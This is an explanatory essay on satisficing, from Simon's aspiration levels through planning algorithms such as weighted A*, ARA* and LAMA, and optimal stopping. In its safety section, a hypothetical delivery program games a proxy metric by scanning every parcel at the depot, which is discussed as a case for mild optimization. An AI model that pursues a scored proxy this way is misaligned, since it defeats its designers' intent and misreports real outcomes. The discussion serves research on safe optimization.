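# Satisficing to save computation and satisficing as restraint: what survives when computing is abundant

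## What is satisficing, and for what two reasons is it done?

To satisfice is to accept an option that meets a set standard instead of seeking the best one. The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon coined the word in 1956 from "satisfy" and "suffice" (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2015). *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, the paper that recounts this, also gives two reasons to satisfice. The best option may take too much effort to find, or the objective that defines "best" may be a poor one. People who write planning programs have mostly been concerned with the first reason. Some AI safety researchers start from the second, and want systems that stop at a good enough option even when the best is easy to find.

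### One parcel, three agents

It is 11 a.m., and a program has to get a parcel from a depot to a customer by noon. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to the goal, such as loading the van, taking the ring road, turning off at the bridge and handing over the parcel. The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions, measured here in minutes, and a plan is optimal if no other plan costs less. Suppose the optimal plan takes 31 minutes, and a search finds a 38-minute plan within a second.

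Three agents face this task. A maximizer, which always takes the option it rates highest, compares every route and drives the 31-minute one. A thrifty agent settles for a 38-minute route because checking the rest would take an hour of computing and could save only a few minutes of driving. A restrained agent settles for a 38-minute route because it gets the parcel there before noon, which is all its designers asked for.

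The thrifty agent and the restrained agent look the same to an observer until both get a computer that can check every route instantly. The thrifty agent then switches to the 31-minute route, while the restrained agent drives as before. The thrifty agent was satisficing for tractability, meaning it stopped short of the best route because finding it took too much computation. The restrained agent satisfices for restraint, meaning it deliberately stops short of the best route even when it could find it. Both can use the same aspiration level, the standard an option must reach to count as good enough, such as arriving within sixty minutes.

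Travel times are rarely certain, so a maximizer also has to compare options with uncertain outcomes. The usual measure is expected utility, the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the motorway takes 30 minutes nine times in ten and 90 minutes otherwise, it takes 36 minutes on average. An agent that puts the same value on every minute saved will prefer it to side streets that always take 38 minutes.

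### Simon's account

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) explained that that kind of choice requires the chooser to know the possible outcomes of every option, put a value on each, rank all the values consistently and, for expected utility, supply the probabilities as well. He saw no evidence that people do or can do this when a choice is at all complex. He wanted a notion of rationality that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have.

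Simon's replacement uses a coarser scale of value, which scores an outcome 1 if it is satisfactory and 0 if it is not. The chooser looks for a set of satisfactory outcomes, then for an action whose possible outcomes all fall inside that set. In chess, this means looking for a good move rather than the best one. Simon tried this roughly on two middle-game positions. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, but a search aimed only at clearly won positions needed to consider fewer than 100.

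Options also tend to arrive one after another. Simon's example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable and must answer each offer before hearing the next. He anticipated the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even though both are satisfactory. Part of his answer was that the seller may never have both offers at once. He added that a scale with only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, may be a fair approximation anyway when extra money brings less and less extra satisfaction. When several acceptable offers arrive on the same day, the seller in his appendix takes the highest.

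The aspiration level changes with experience. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) credited Kurt Lewin and other psychologists with the idea that aspirations rise when good alternatives are plentiful and fall when they are scarce. This adjustment also lets the theory handle cases where no option meets the level, or many do. The level falls until an option meets it, or rises until only a few do.

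A seller who knew the odds could do better than adjust the acceptance price by trial and error. Simon showed that the best acceptance price for any day equals the price the seller can expect from carrying on. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be $10,000, $16,000 or $25,000, and the seller must take whatever comes on the last day. That last offer is worth $17,000 on average, so on the day before, the seller should turn down anything less. A day earlier, the seller who waits has a one in three chance of getting $25,000 the next day and otherwise expects $17,000. That averages about $19,700, which becomes the acceptance price. With ten days still to come, it is about $24,800. Because waiting costs this seller nothing, the standard of "good enough" gets closer to the best possible offer the more days remain.

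Simon's ordinary seller doesn't know the odds and so cannot do this calculation. The seller instead starts with a high price and adjusts it by trial, but the aspiration level still moves in the same direction. Simon suggested measuring how hard it is to find a satisfactory option by the cost of better information about the options, so a fall in that cost would raise the aspiration level. In his Nobel lecture, he allowed that, in the long run, choice with adapting aspirations might coincide with optimal choice once search costs are counted. He also expected the advice of decision theory to change as computers grew more powerful. This kind of satisficing therefore moves closer to maximizing as search gets easier.

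Part of Simon's argument for satisficing does not depend on how much effort search takes. In Milwaukee in the 1930s, he watched two officials argue over how to divide money between maintaining playgrounds and supervising play. They agreed on the programme's aims but could not measure how either kind of spending contributed to them, so they could not compare what an extra dollar would achieve in each. His 1955 paper describes a person comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige, who has no common unit for the three but can still set a minimum for each. A faster computer would find this person more jobs, but it would not tell them how much salary to give up for a better climate or more prestige.

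### Three things called satisficing

The house seller follows a stopping rule for search, examining options in turn and stopping at the first that reaches the aspiration level. The rule gives no reason to pass over a better option that turns up at the same moment.

A threshold can also be part of the goal itself, so that exceeding it by a wider margin adds no value. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (Li, Wang and Zhou, 2025) expresses such a goal as a utility of 1 above a threshold x₀ and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is 1 − F(x₀), where F(x₀) is the probability that the outcome does not exceed x₀. An agent with this goal is also a maximizer, because it maximizes the probability of exceeding the threshold. In the parcel case, it chooses the side streets, which always get the parcel there before noon, over the motorway, which is quicker on average but late one time in ten. It is indifferent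 between two routes that are both certain to arrive in time. How far this goal restrains a capable agent, say one whose task is to paint a single car pink, depends on how the agent responds to any small remaining doubt about whether it has succeeded.

Reverdy and colleagues separate the threshold from the decision to stop looking. They study bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown average rewards and learns from the rewards it receives. They call an option satisfying if its average reward reaches a level M. Separately, they ask how confident the agent must be that an option is satisfying, and use "sufficiency" for a standard short of certainty. Depending on the objective, the agent explores either indefinitely or only a finite number of times, so even an agent with a modest goal may never finish checking that it has met it.

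The effect of satisficing depends on how high the threshold is set. In *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026) study a bandit agent they designed, whose threshold is called the aspiration level. One setting places this level midway between the best and second-best average rewards. Only the best option then passes, so satisficing is the same as optimizing. If the level is higher than any option can reach, the agent keeps exploring indefinitely.

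"Satisficing" can also mean refusing the better of two known options. For example, an agent knows of a 31-minute route and a 38-minute route, rates the shorter one higher by its own standard, and would give up nothing by taking it, but drives the longer one. Simon's seller never does this, though the philosopher Michael Slote has argued that such refusals are sometimes rational.

### Letting the price fall to zero

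Whichever of these forms stopping takes, we can separate the reasons for it by asking whether each would remain if computation were free. Free computation is an idealization of abundant compute, the condition in which further search costs almost nothing compared with what it could gain. The test changes nothing else, so a house seller still has to wait for buyers, and the Milwaukee officials still lack a common measure.

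When computing is abundant, a stopping rule adopted only to save computation no longer has a justification. If the goal itself is to meet a threshold, further search gains nothing once an option is certain to meet it, but while any doubt remains, there is reason to keep computing to reduce it. Refusing the better of two known options was never a way to save computation, so abundant computing doesn't change the case for it, and it still needs a justification.

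Some threshold behaviour does not come from saving effort. Shinriki and colleagues cite foraging studies in which animals that fall short of the food they need tend to prefer variable sources, while animals with enough tend to prefer reliable ones. An animal that will starve on the average meal has reason to gamble, even with unlimited time to think. Shinriki and colleagues conclude that satisficing is more than an approximation to optimizing that uses less computation. That seems right for the foragers, but it does not show that an artificial agent with a threshold would be safe, since an agent following the same pattern would take bigger risks when below its threshold.

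### A reason to stop that free computing does not remove

The safety argument starts from another device Simon listed for making hard decisions tractable, which is to replace a broad goal with subgoals whose achievement people can observe and measure. A proxy objective is a measurable goal that a system pursues in place of what its designers want. The delivery firm wants customers to have their parcels, but its program counts how many parcels the drivers have scanned as "delivered" before noon. For most plans, a higher count means that more customers have their parcels, but a plan in which the driver scans every parcel at the depot at eleven o'clock and goes home also gets a perfect score.

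Whether the program finds that plan depends on optimization pressure, or how strongly a process selects for high scores on its objective. The simplest way to apply it is best-of-n, which draws n candidates and keeps the one that scores highest. If one candidate plan in a thousand uses the scanning trick, the trick turns up and wins about 1% of the time with ten draws, 63% with a thousand, and 99% with five thousand. Abundant computing makes a large n practical, so it gives the restrained agent a stronger reason to stop even as it removes the thrifty agent's reason.

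Better measurement would help the delivery firm, so the argument for restraint also depends on the claim that some flaw always remains. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab in Paris, defends that claim. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they make it a target. The paper argues that perfectly translating a developer's intent into a formal objective is practically impossible, and that nobody can tell in advance at what point a proxy will break down under optimization pressure. It concludes that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimization. But an aspiration level is hard to set for the same reason, because nobody can show that it is on the safe side of an unknown point.

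Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that, under the conditions they state, pursuing a fixed objective that scores outcomes with enough competence leads to catastrophe, while simple or even random behaviour is safe. They add that constraining capability by the right amount both averts the catastrophe and yields valuable outcomes. Satisficing for restraint is harder to achieve than this, because the agent must keep its full capability without using all of it to maximise the score. The general aim is to design systems that avoid undesirable behaviour even when the objective does not match the designers' intentions. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, had already identified this as one of two main technical obstacles.

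Mild optimization is the proposal to build agents that, by design and at any level of capability, pursue a goal without pushing its score to the extreme. LessWrong contributors plex and TurnTrout (2020) describe it as a way of mitigating Goodhart's law. Such an agent needs a reason for restraint other than saving computation, because a system that holds back only to save computation will stop holding back once computation is abundant.

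Passing the test would not stop restraint from reducing performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, considers limiting how much, or in what way, a system optimizes while it is running. In its assessment, a conservative version, which restricts all of the agent's planning and execution, would reduce performance so much that it is unlikely to be a worthwhile safeguard. The paper describes rewarding an agent for plans that a trusted overseer approves of as more promising, though it leaves open whether such methods can be made competitive.

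## Why do planning programs accept imperfect plans, and what do they do with more time?

A computer finds the quickest route for one van and one parcel almost at once, so an agent that satisfices to save computation gains little. The problem is much harder when the same program has to order two hundred deliveries, match drivers to vans and keep two vans from using the same loading bay at once. Every extra parcel multiplies the number of possible plans, and a program that had to find the cheapest one could search for hours. Most planning programs therefore return a plan that they cannot prove is the best, and many use any time left over to improve it.

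### How hard it is to find the cheapest plan

Complexity theorists sort problems by how fast the work grows as the problem gets bigger. They call a problem easy if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP, and is NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Its hardest members are PSPACE-complete. Most researchers assume these are harder than the NP-complete problems, though nobody has proved it.

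Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, placed planning on this scale using STRIPS, a simple language for describing planning problems. In STRIPS, a state is a list of facts, each true or false, and an action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and postconditions, which hold after it. For example, loading the van requires the van and the parcel to be at the depot. Afterwards "parcel in van" is true and "parcel at depot" is false. There is no uncertainty, and the planner has a full description of the starting state. Even so, Bylander proved that deciding whether such a problem has any plan is PSPACE-complete. This remains true if no action has more than two preconditions and two postconditions. Deciding whether there is a plan of at most k steps is also PSPACE-complete.

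One part of the proof shows that planning needs only a modest amount of memory. Fifty facts allow about 10¹⁵ states, and a plan may have to pass through a large share of them. To check whether a plan of a given length leads from one state to another, an algorithm can try every state as a midpoint and check the two halves separately. About fifty halvings reduce the length to a single step, so the algorithm never has to store more than about fifty midpoints, but it needs an astronomical amount of time. The other part shows that actions can simulate, step by step, any computer with limited memory. A fast general planner could therefore quickly solve every problem in PSPACE.

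This result puts finding any plan and finding the shortest plan in the same class, so it does not explain why planners accept imperfect plans. In narrower problems, the shortest plan can be harder to find. Suppose each action needs only one fact to be true and makes only one other fact true. Bylander showed that finding some plan is then easy, while finding the shortest is NP-complete, because one subgoal can help with several goals and it is hard to choose the smallest set of subgoals that covers them all. Researchers are still studying such restricted cases. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS_1^1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) examines actions with one precondition and one effect, where planning is known to be NP-hard but not known to be in NP.

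The same gap appears in the problems researchers use to compare planners. Helmert (2006), in *New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks*, analysed the domains, or families of problems, from the third and fourth International Planning Competitions. In five domains, Depot, Driverlog, Rovers, Satellite and Zenotravel, a program can find a plan in polynomial time by handling one subgoal at a time, but finding the shortest plan is NP-hard. For example, a courier can always deliver one parcel, drive back to the depot and fetch the next. Finding the shortest plan is harder because it requires working out which deliveries to combine.

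PSR and Airport are exceptions to this pattern. In PSR, the task is to restore power after a fault by opening and closing switches without feeding a faulty line. Helmert proved that a greedy procedure finds the shortest plan in polynomial time. It opens every switch that connects a faulty line to a line that can safely have power, then closes other switches one at a time, always choosing one that brings power to at least one more line. In Airport, which models aircraft taxiing on the ground, finding any plan is already PSPACE-complete. Some Airport tasks have shortest plans with exponentially many actions, so a program would need exponential time just to output one.

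Helmert's earlier paper, *On the Complexity of Planning in Transportation Domains* (2001), concludes that where finding an optimal plan is no harder than finding any plan at all, there is "no reason to be content with long plans". Satisficing to keep planning tractable is thus justified in Driverlog but not in PSR.

A planner that doesn't look for an optimal plan can sometimes still guarantee one that is close to optimal. *Approximation Properties of Planning Benchmarks* (Helmert, Mattmüller and Röger, 2006) classifies the domains of the first four planning competitions by how close to the optimum a polynomial-time algorithm can get. In some of the hard domains, such an algorithm can always find a plan whose cost is within a fixed multiple of the optimum.

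### A*, greedy search and the weight between them

Most planners guide their search with a heuristic, a quick estimate h(s) of the cost of getting from a state s to the goal. For a van, h(s) could be the straight-line distance to the customer divided by the van's top speed. This never exceeds the true remaining time, because no road is shorter than the straight line and the van cannot exceed its top speed. A heuristic that never overestimates is called admissible. Consistency is a slightly stronger condition. A heuristic is consistent if it is 0 at the goal and no step lowers it by more than the step costs, so that h(s) ≤ c(s, s′) + h(s′) for every step from s to s′, where c(s, s′) is the cost of the step.

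The standard algorithm for finding a lowest-cost plan is A* (pronounced "A star"). It keeps a list of states that it has reached but not yet expanded, where expanding a state means generating all the states that one more action can lead to. For each state s, g(s) is the lowest cost of any route to s found so far, and f(s) = g(s) + h(s) estimates the total cost of a plan that passes through s. A* always expands the state with the lowest f, and stops when the goal has the lowest f. If the heuristic h is admissible, the resulting plan is optimal, because every alternative still on the list would cost at least as much.

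To keep this guarantee, A* has to examine every partial plan that might still lead to a lower-cost solution. Greedy best-first search avoids this by ignoring the cost so far and always expanding the state with the lowest h, the one that seems nearest to the goal. It tends to find a plan quickly, but the plan can be arbitrarily bad.

Weighted A* is a compromise between A* and greedy search. It ranks states by f(s) = g(s) + w·h(s), where the weight w is at least 1. With w = 1 it is ordinary A*, and as w grows it behaves more like greedy search. Suppose the parcel program has two partial plans. The first has used 5 minutes of travel and has an estimated 20 to go. The second has used 30 minutes and has an estimated 6 to go. A* gives them values of 25 and 36, so it pursues the first plan and eventually finds the 31-minute route. With w = 2 the values become 45 and 42, so the search extends the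 second plan and finds a 38-minute route to the customer. It stops there because 38 is lower than the first plan's value of 45.

Weighted A* also comes with a suboptimality bound, a proven limit on how many times costlier a plan can be than the cheapest one. If the heuristic is admissible, the plan costs at most w times the optimum. To see why, let C* be the cost of the cheapest plan. Until the search ends, the list always contains some state s on a cheapest route, with g(s) equal to the least cost of reaching it. Because h does not overestimate, g(s) + h(s) ≤ C*. It follows that

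g(s) + w·h(s) ≤ w·(g(s) + h(s)) ≤ w·C*.

The search accepts a plan only when the plan's cost is no higher than any value on the list, so the cost is at most w·C*. In the parcel case, this guarantees a route of no more than 62 minutes, and the search found one of 38. The bound covers the worst case, and plans are often much better than it requires.

A more accurate heuristic would let A* expand fewer states, but better estimates are unlikely to replace the weight in the early competition domains where optimal planning is NP-hard. *How Good is Almost Perfect?* examines estimates that fall short of the true remaining cost by only a constant amount. If a polynomial-time algorithm could compute such an estimate in any of these domains, then P would equal NP, meaning that every problem in NP would have a polynomial-time algorithm. Few researchers expect that. Optimal search takes so much computation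 in these domains because the problems themselves are hard.

### ARA*: lowering the weight and keeping the work

Choosing a weight means deciding in advance how much quality to give up for speed, which is awkward when nobody knows how long the planner will have. An anytime planner avoids this choice by finding some plan quickly and improving it until something stops it. Thayer, Benton and Helmert (2012), in *Better Parameter-Free Anytime Search by Minimizing Time Between Solutions*, argue that when the deadline is unknown, such a planner should always pursue the improvement it can reach soonest. Plain A* does badly by this standard because it produces no plan until it finds the optimal one.

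A simple anytime planner would run weighted A* repeatedly, with a smaller weight each time. Each run would give a tighter guarantee but repeat most of the previous run's work. Likhachev, Gordon and Thrun (2003) designed ARA* (Anytime Repairing A*) to avoid this repetition.

ARA* starts with a large weight, say w = 3, and runs a weighted search that expands each state at most once. When it finds a lower-cost route to a state it has already expanded, the costs it computed for the states beyond that one are out of date. ARA* puts the state on a second list for later instead of correcting those costs at once. Likhachev and colleagues proved that, even with this shortcut, the plan costs at most w times the optimum.

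When the search ends, ARA* publishes its plan with a bound. The bound is either w or the ratio of the plan's cost to the lowest unweighted value of g + h among the states on both lists, whichever is smaller. Unless the current plan is already optimal, no plan can cost less than that lowest value, so the ratio limits how much room for improvement is left. In the parcel example, the current plan takes 38 minutes and the lowest g + h on the list is 25, so the program can publish a bound of 38/25 = 1.52, which is tighter than the weight of 2. The true ratio is 38/31, or about 1.23, but the program cannot calculate it without finding the 31-minute route.

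ARA* then lowers the weight a little, merges the two lists, re-ranks the states and searches again. States with correct costs keep them, and the new search starts only from the states on the merged list. Likhachev and colleagues found that small reductions work better than large ones, because they often yield a better plan anyway and a large reduction can make the next search expand too many states.

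The bound reaches 1 because the weight w does. In a finite problem, each search ends because it expands every state at most once, and a fixed number of reductions brings w down to 1. The plan is then optimal. The bound can reach 1 earlier if the lowest g + h on the lists rises to the cost of the plan.

Likhachev and colleagues showed how much work this reuse saves by running ARA* on a small grid with weights of 2.5, 1.5 and 1. The three searches expanded 13, 1 and 9 cells, for a total of 23. A search from scratch at a weight of 1.5 would have expanded 15 cells, and a single optimal search from scratch expanded 20. ARA* therefore found the optimal path by expanding only three more cells than the single optimal search, and it had a usable path after the first 13.

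The savings matter more on a simulated robot arm with six joints, which has over 3 billion possible states. Starting from w = 3, ARA* found a first plan in about 0.05 seconds, whereas an optimal search ran out of memory. Likhachev and colleagues then simplified the surroundings until an optimal search could finish, which took about 5.3 minutes. ARA* took about 5.5 minutes, or about 4% longer, to find a plan and prove it optimal, even though it produced a long series of intermediate plans while lowering its weight from 3 to 1 in steps of 0.02.

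In a further experiment, moving the joints near the base had a higher cost, which made the heuristic less informative. ARA* began with w = 10 and had 30 minutes. It lowered its bound to 4.5 in 11.7 seconds, while repeated weighted A* searches took 27.4 minutes to reach the same bound. In the rest of the half hour, ARA* lowered the bound only to 3.92. It found the best plan of the three methods compared, with a cost of 200, but the bound showed only that the optimal cost was between about 51 and 200.

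The work began with a different machine, an outdoor rover that has to plan its position, heading and speed together. On a map about 90 metres across, this gives more than 20 million states. An optimal search took 11.2 seconds, while ARA* had its first plan after 0.56 seconds. The rover could set off on that plan while the search continued. It needed the imperfect plan only temporarily, because within 25 seconds the weight had come down to 1 and the rover had the best plan for the rest of the journey. A rover that waited for the optimal plan would still have been near its starting point by then.

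### LAMA: starting again from the beginning

ARA* needs a consistent heuristic, which people usually design for the task at hand, as with the arm and the rover. *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2010) describes LAMA, which has to work on any problem written in a standard planning language and so derives its heuristics from the problem description.

One of LAMA's two heuristics counts landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point in every plan. If a box has to go by truck to an airport and then by plane to another city, "box at the airport" and "box in the plane" are landmarks, and the number of landmarks still to be achieved is a rough estimate of the distance to the goal. The other, the FF heuristic, solves a simplified version of the problem in which no action makes a fact false, and uses the cost of the resulting plan as its estimate. LAMA keeps a separate list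 for each heuristic and alternates between them, so that one can help where the other gives poor guidance.

LAMA first runs a greedy best-first search to find a plan as quickly as possible. It then runs weighted A* searches to look for better plans, restarting from the initial state with a lower weight each time it finds one. These searches discard any partial plan that already costs as much as the best plan so far. Once LAMA has a 38-minute plan, for example, it discards every partial plan that has already used 38 minutes.

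Starting again addresses a problem that reuse can make worse, though it looks wasteful compared with ARA*. When a search reaches a goal, its list is full of states near that goal, which have low estimates because they are close. A search that continues from this list spends most of its effort on the end of the plan, so it may take a very long time to return to a mistake in the first few steps.

Richter and Westphal illustrate this with a grid that has two goals, where the heuristic makes the left side look shorter than it is. A search with w = 2 goes left and finds a path of cost 6. If it continues from the old list with w = 1.5, it searches many cells near the first path and finds another path of cost 6 that also starts to the left. A fresh search with w = 1.5 soon tries the cell to the right of the start and finds the optimal path, of cost 5. In an earlier comparison on all the competition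 tasks from 1998 to 2006, restarting did notably better than the other anytime methods tested, including ARA*. Thayer and colleagues point out that a restarted search can still reuse stored heuristic values and any lower-cost routes that earlier searches found.

The 2008 competition, which LAMA won, shaped this design. Each planner had 30 minutes per task. For each task it solved, it received a score equal to the cost of the best known plan divided by the cost of its own, so a plan taking 38 minutes to carry out would score 0.82 if the best known plan took 31. Finishing early added nothing to the score, so it made sense to use the full half hour. The contest was called the "sequential satisficing track", but "satisficing" meant only that planners did not have to prove their plans optimal. The scoring rule had no aspiration level, since a lower-cost plan always scored higher.

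On the 270 tasks of that competition, LAMA scored 227. Richter and Westphal calculated that it would have scored 218 if stopped after a tenth of the time and 183 after a hundredth, or 18 seconds. Their corrected version of the planner would have scored 182 with only its first plans and 227 with its final ones. Extra time raised the score, but the last 27 minutes of each run added only 9 of the 227 points.

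A high score also doesn't guarantee that a planner's plans are close to optimal, because it compares them only with the best plans found so far. LAMA's competition score fell from 236 to 227 when Richter and Westphal found better plans for some tasks and recalculated it, although LAMA's own plans had not changed.

LAMA cannot supply that limit because the bound for weighted A* depends on h never exceeding the true remaining cost, and both of LAMA's heuristics can overestimate it. In the parcel example, if the heuristic wrongly estimates 40 minutes for the rest of the first partial plan, that plan's value is 45 even with w = 1. The search then finishes the second plan and returns the 38-minute route, which is not optimal.

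Part of the distortion is deliberate. LAMA adds 1 to the cost of every action when it computes its estimates, because a search guided by cost alone can keep trying zero-cost actions without getting nearer to the goal. It therefore ranks two actions of cost 1 ahead of five that cost nothing. Considering cost can also prevent a planner from finding any plan in time. In the 2008 competition, all of LAMA's cost-sensitive competitors scored lower than a baseline planner that ignored costs. Richter, Westphal and Helmert (2011), in *LAMA 2008 and 2011*, describe the version for the next competition, which starts with a greedy search that ignores costs so that it finds a plan before it looks for a low-cost one.

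LAMA's estimates can't rule out a better plan, so it can prove a plan optimal only by exhausting the search space, which it seldom does. Percassi, Gerevini and Geffner (2017), in *Improving Plan Quality through Heuristics for Guiding and Pruning the Search*, ran LAMA for up to 30 minutes per task on problems with varying action costs. It exhausted the space on 30 of 280 tasks from the 2011 competition and 3 of 180 from the 2014 competition. They then added an admissible heuristic, which let LAMA discard any partial plan that provably could not beat the best plan so far. With this addition, LAMA exhausted the space on 46 and 7 tasks, respectively. On the 2011 tasks, this version found better plans than plain LAMA 33 times, but worse plans 24 times because computing the added heuristic takes time.

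### What "converges toward optimality" claims

*Revisiting Landmarks* (2025) describes LAMA as a planner that "keeps finding better plans until optimal ones are found". Its comparison uses the best plan LAMA found within 30 minutes, which may not have been optimal. This is consistent with the description, which is about what happens if the search runs to its end.

ARA* provably ends up with an optimal plan, and its bound reaches 1, if the heuristic is consistent, every action has a positive cost, the number of states is finite, and the computer has enough time and memory. LAMA's plan is optimal once the search has exhausted a finite space. Percassi and colleagues say their own versions find an optimal plan given sufficient time and memory, and otherwise report only a satisfactory one. More time would not have helped ARA* and its competitors on a simulated arm with 20 joints and over 10²⁶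 states, because they ran out of memory.

The claim does not cover speed. The cost of the best plan found so far falls in jumps, and between jumps the planner finds nothing better. During those periods, an observer can't tell whether the planner is stuck or already has the optimal plan but hasn't yet proved it. A published bound helps distinguish the two cases by combining the cost of the best plan found with a lower limit on the cost of any plan. The optimal cost lies between these two values, and the planner has to close the gap by lowering the first and raising the second.

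Recent planners differ in how much computation they devote to the lower limit. In multi-agent path finding, a planner has to route many robots at once without collisions. *AOC-CBS* (2026) contrasts several approaches. One popular method, MAPF-LNS, quickly finds routes for all the robots, then repeatedly replans the routes of a few, keeping the new routes if the total cost drops. It can handle hundreds of robots, but it computes no lower limit and does not converge to the optimum even with unlimited time. LaCAM* also finds its first solution very quickly, and it does converge to the optimum.

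The planner AOC-CBS works on both limits. It starts by giving every robot its lowest-cost route, ignoring the other robots. Where two robots would collide, it adds a constraint that keeps one of them away. *The Cost of Classical Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2026) explains that constraints can only accumulate, so the lowest-cost candidate still under consideration always gives a lower limit on the optimal cost. Meanwhile, the planner repairs candidates into collision-free solutions, and the best of these gives an upper limit. A user who stops the search early gets a plan and a limit on how far it is from optimal.

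Raising the lower limit can take effort. *Probabilistic Focal Search* (2026) addresses a kind of search in which the planner may choose freely among states whose f is at most w times the lowest f on its list. If that lowest value stays the same for a long time, promising states just above the threshold stay out of reach. The proposed method switches at random between following the heuristic and working on the states that keep the lowest value down. Its anytime version outperformed every other anytime method tested on a variant of the travelling salesman problem. It gained less on a sorting puzzle where the lowest value already rose quickly.

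Multi-Heuristic A*, an earlier planner, combines several heuristics but requires its user to fix the suboptimality factor before the search begins. *A-MHA* (2025) presents an anytime version that drops this requirement, for users who do not know enough about the problem to choose a sensible factor. It quickly produces a low-quality plan and then moves toward the optimum. *Bilevel MCTS for Amortized O(1) Node Selection in Classical Planning* (2025) still uses LAMA as a baseline, in runs of 300 and 1,800 seconds.

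"Optimal" also means optimal for the problem as the program represents it. Likhachev and colleagues divided the robot arm's workspace into 50 by 50 cells and allowed its joints to turn only in fixed steps, so ARA* could at best find the optimal movement made of such steps. The methods that *AOC-CBS* compares assume that robots move in discrete time on a shared graph, whereas the AOC-CBS algorithm itself plans in continuous time. A better plan may exist outside the representation, but searching within it cannot find that plan. A plan is also optimal only for the objective the program uses. If the delivery program's objective counts scans, an anytime planner converges toward the scanning trick.

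An anytime planner runs until something outside the search stops it, such as a time limit, full memory or a user who needs an answer. Thayer and colleagues say these planners are appealing because the user can stop them whenever the current plan is good enough. So the user sets the aspiration level, if there is one. In bounded-suboptimal search, that level is part of the program, because someone chooses a factor w beforehand and the search ends with the first plan it can prove to be within that factor of optimal. A designer could deliberately keep w at 2 even when computing is abundant, but ARA* and LAMA lower it whenever they have time to continue. How soon they run out of improvements depends on how fast the cost of computing falls compared with how fast the search grows.

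## How much computing would make satisficing unnecessary?

An agent that satisfices to save computation should stop searching when the expected gain from examining another option no longer justifies the computation. This is an optimal stopping problem, and in simple cases mathematicians can calculate how the aspiration level rises as examining each option takes less computation. The problem is harder for planning programs, because good plans can become extremely rare among the possible ones as a task grows.

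### The price of one more look

Simon's house seller paid nothing to wait but had a last day. Suppose instead that there is no last day and that every look at another option costs a fixed amount c. Each option is worth something between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. If the best option so far is worth m, the next one beats it with probability 1 − m, and when it does, it is better by (1 − m)/2 on average. The expected gain from one more look is therefore (1 − m)²/2. The agent should continue while this is more than c, so the threshold R at which it should stop satisfies

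(1 − R)²/2 = c, which gives R = 1 − √(2c).

*Applications. Markov Models*, a textbook chapter on optimal stopping, derives this formula for prices up to ½. At ½, the threshold reaches 0 and the agent takes the first option it sees. The chapter also shows that the rule is the same whether or not the agent can go back to earlier options. The threshold never changes, so an option the agent has rejected is never worth going back to.

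With c = 0.02, the threshold is 0.8. One option in five reaches it, so the agent needs five looks on average. With c = 0.0002, the threshold is 0.98 and the agent needs about 50 looks. Reducing c a hundredfold therefore makes the agent take ten times as many looks, while c times the average number of looks falls from 0.1 to 0.01. When c = 0, the threshold is 1, the best possible value, because another look could improve on anything lower. On a continuous scale, the agent would almost surely never draw exactly 1, so it would go on looking forever.

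Under the formula, satisficing does not suddenly become unnecessary at any price above zero. The gap between the threshold and a perfect option is proportional to the square root of the price, so the price has to fall to a quarter to halve the gap. If the price of computing halved every year, the gap would halve every two years. At a price of 0.0002, the agent gives up at most 0.02 by stopping, so for many purposes it might as well be a maximizer.

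That conclusion depends on there being a ceiling on how good an option can be. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) covers a case with no ceiling, in which values follow an exponential distribution, so higher values are ever rarer but always possible. If the average value is 1 and each look has a price of c, the threshold for stopping is ln(1/c). As the price falls from 0.02 to 0.0002, the threshold rises from about 3.9 to about 8.5, and the average number of looks rises from 50 to 5,000. The agent uses the whole saving to look more often, so it spends as much on looking as before. Because there is no best option to reach in this case, cheaper computing raises the standard for what is good enough but can't make satisficing unnecessary.

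Kalayci and colleagues apply the same threshold equation to language models. Best-of-n fixes the number of responses in advance, although some prompts produce a good response after a few samples and others need many. Their program treats each response as an option that takes some computing to examine. The distribution of scores is unknown beforehand, so the program uses the scores seen so far to calculate a cautious upper limit on the right threshold, and stops when its best response passes that limit. Errors in the estimate therefore usually make it continue too long rather than stop too soon. On two public sets of prompts, the program matched the scores of best-of-n with 15–35% fewer responses on average. *BEACON* (2025) describes a related rule that updates its estimate of the score distribution after each sample. It tends to stop earlier when each sample takes more computing, and to continue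 longer when the estimate is less certain.

Both programs satisfice to keep the computation manageable, and in both, a person sets the penalty for each response. With a lower penalty, the program generates more responses before it settles.

### Deciding when to stop thinking

The house seller sees at once what an offer is worth, but an agent thinking through a decision has to estimate what more thinking would achieve before doing it. In 1952 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished Type I rationality, which follows decision theory regardless of the cost of reasoning, from Type II rationality, which takes that cost into account. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) gave programs a way to apply Type II rationality by defining the expected value of computation as the expected improvement in the decision from more computing, minus the cost of that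 computing.

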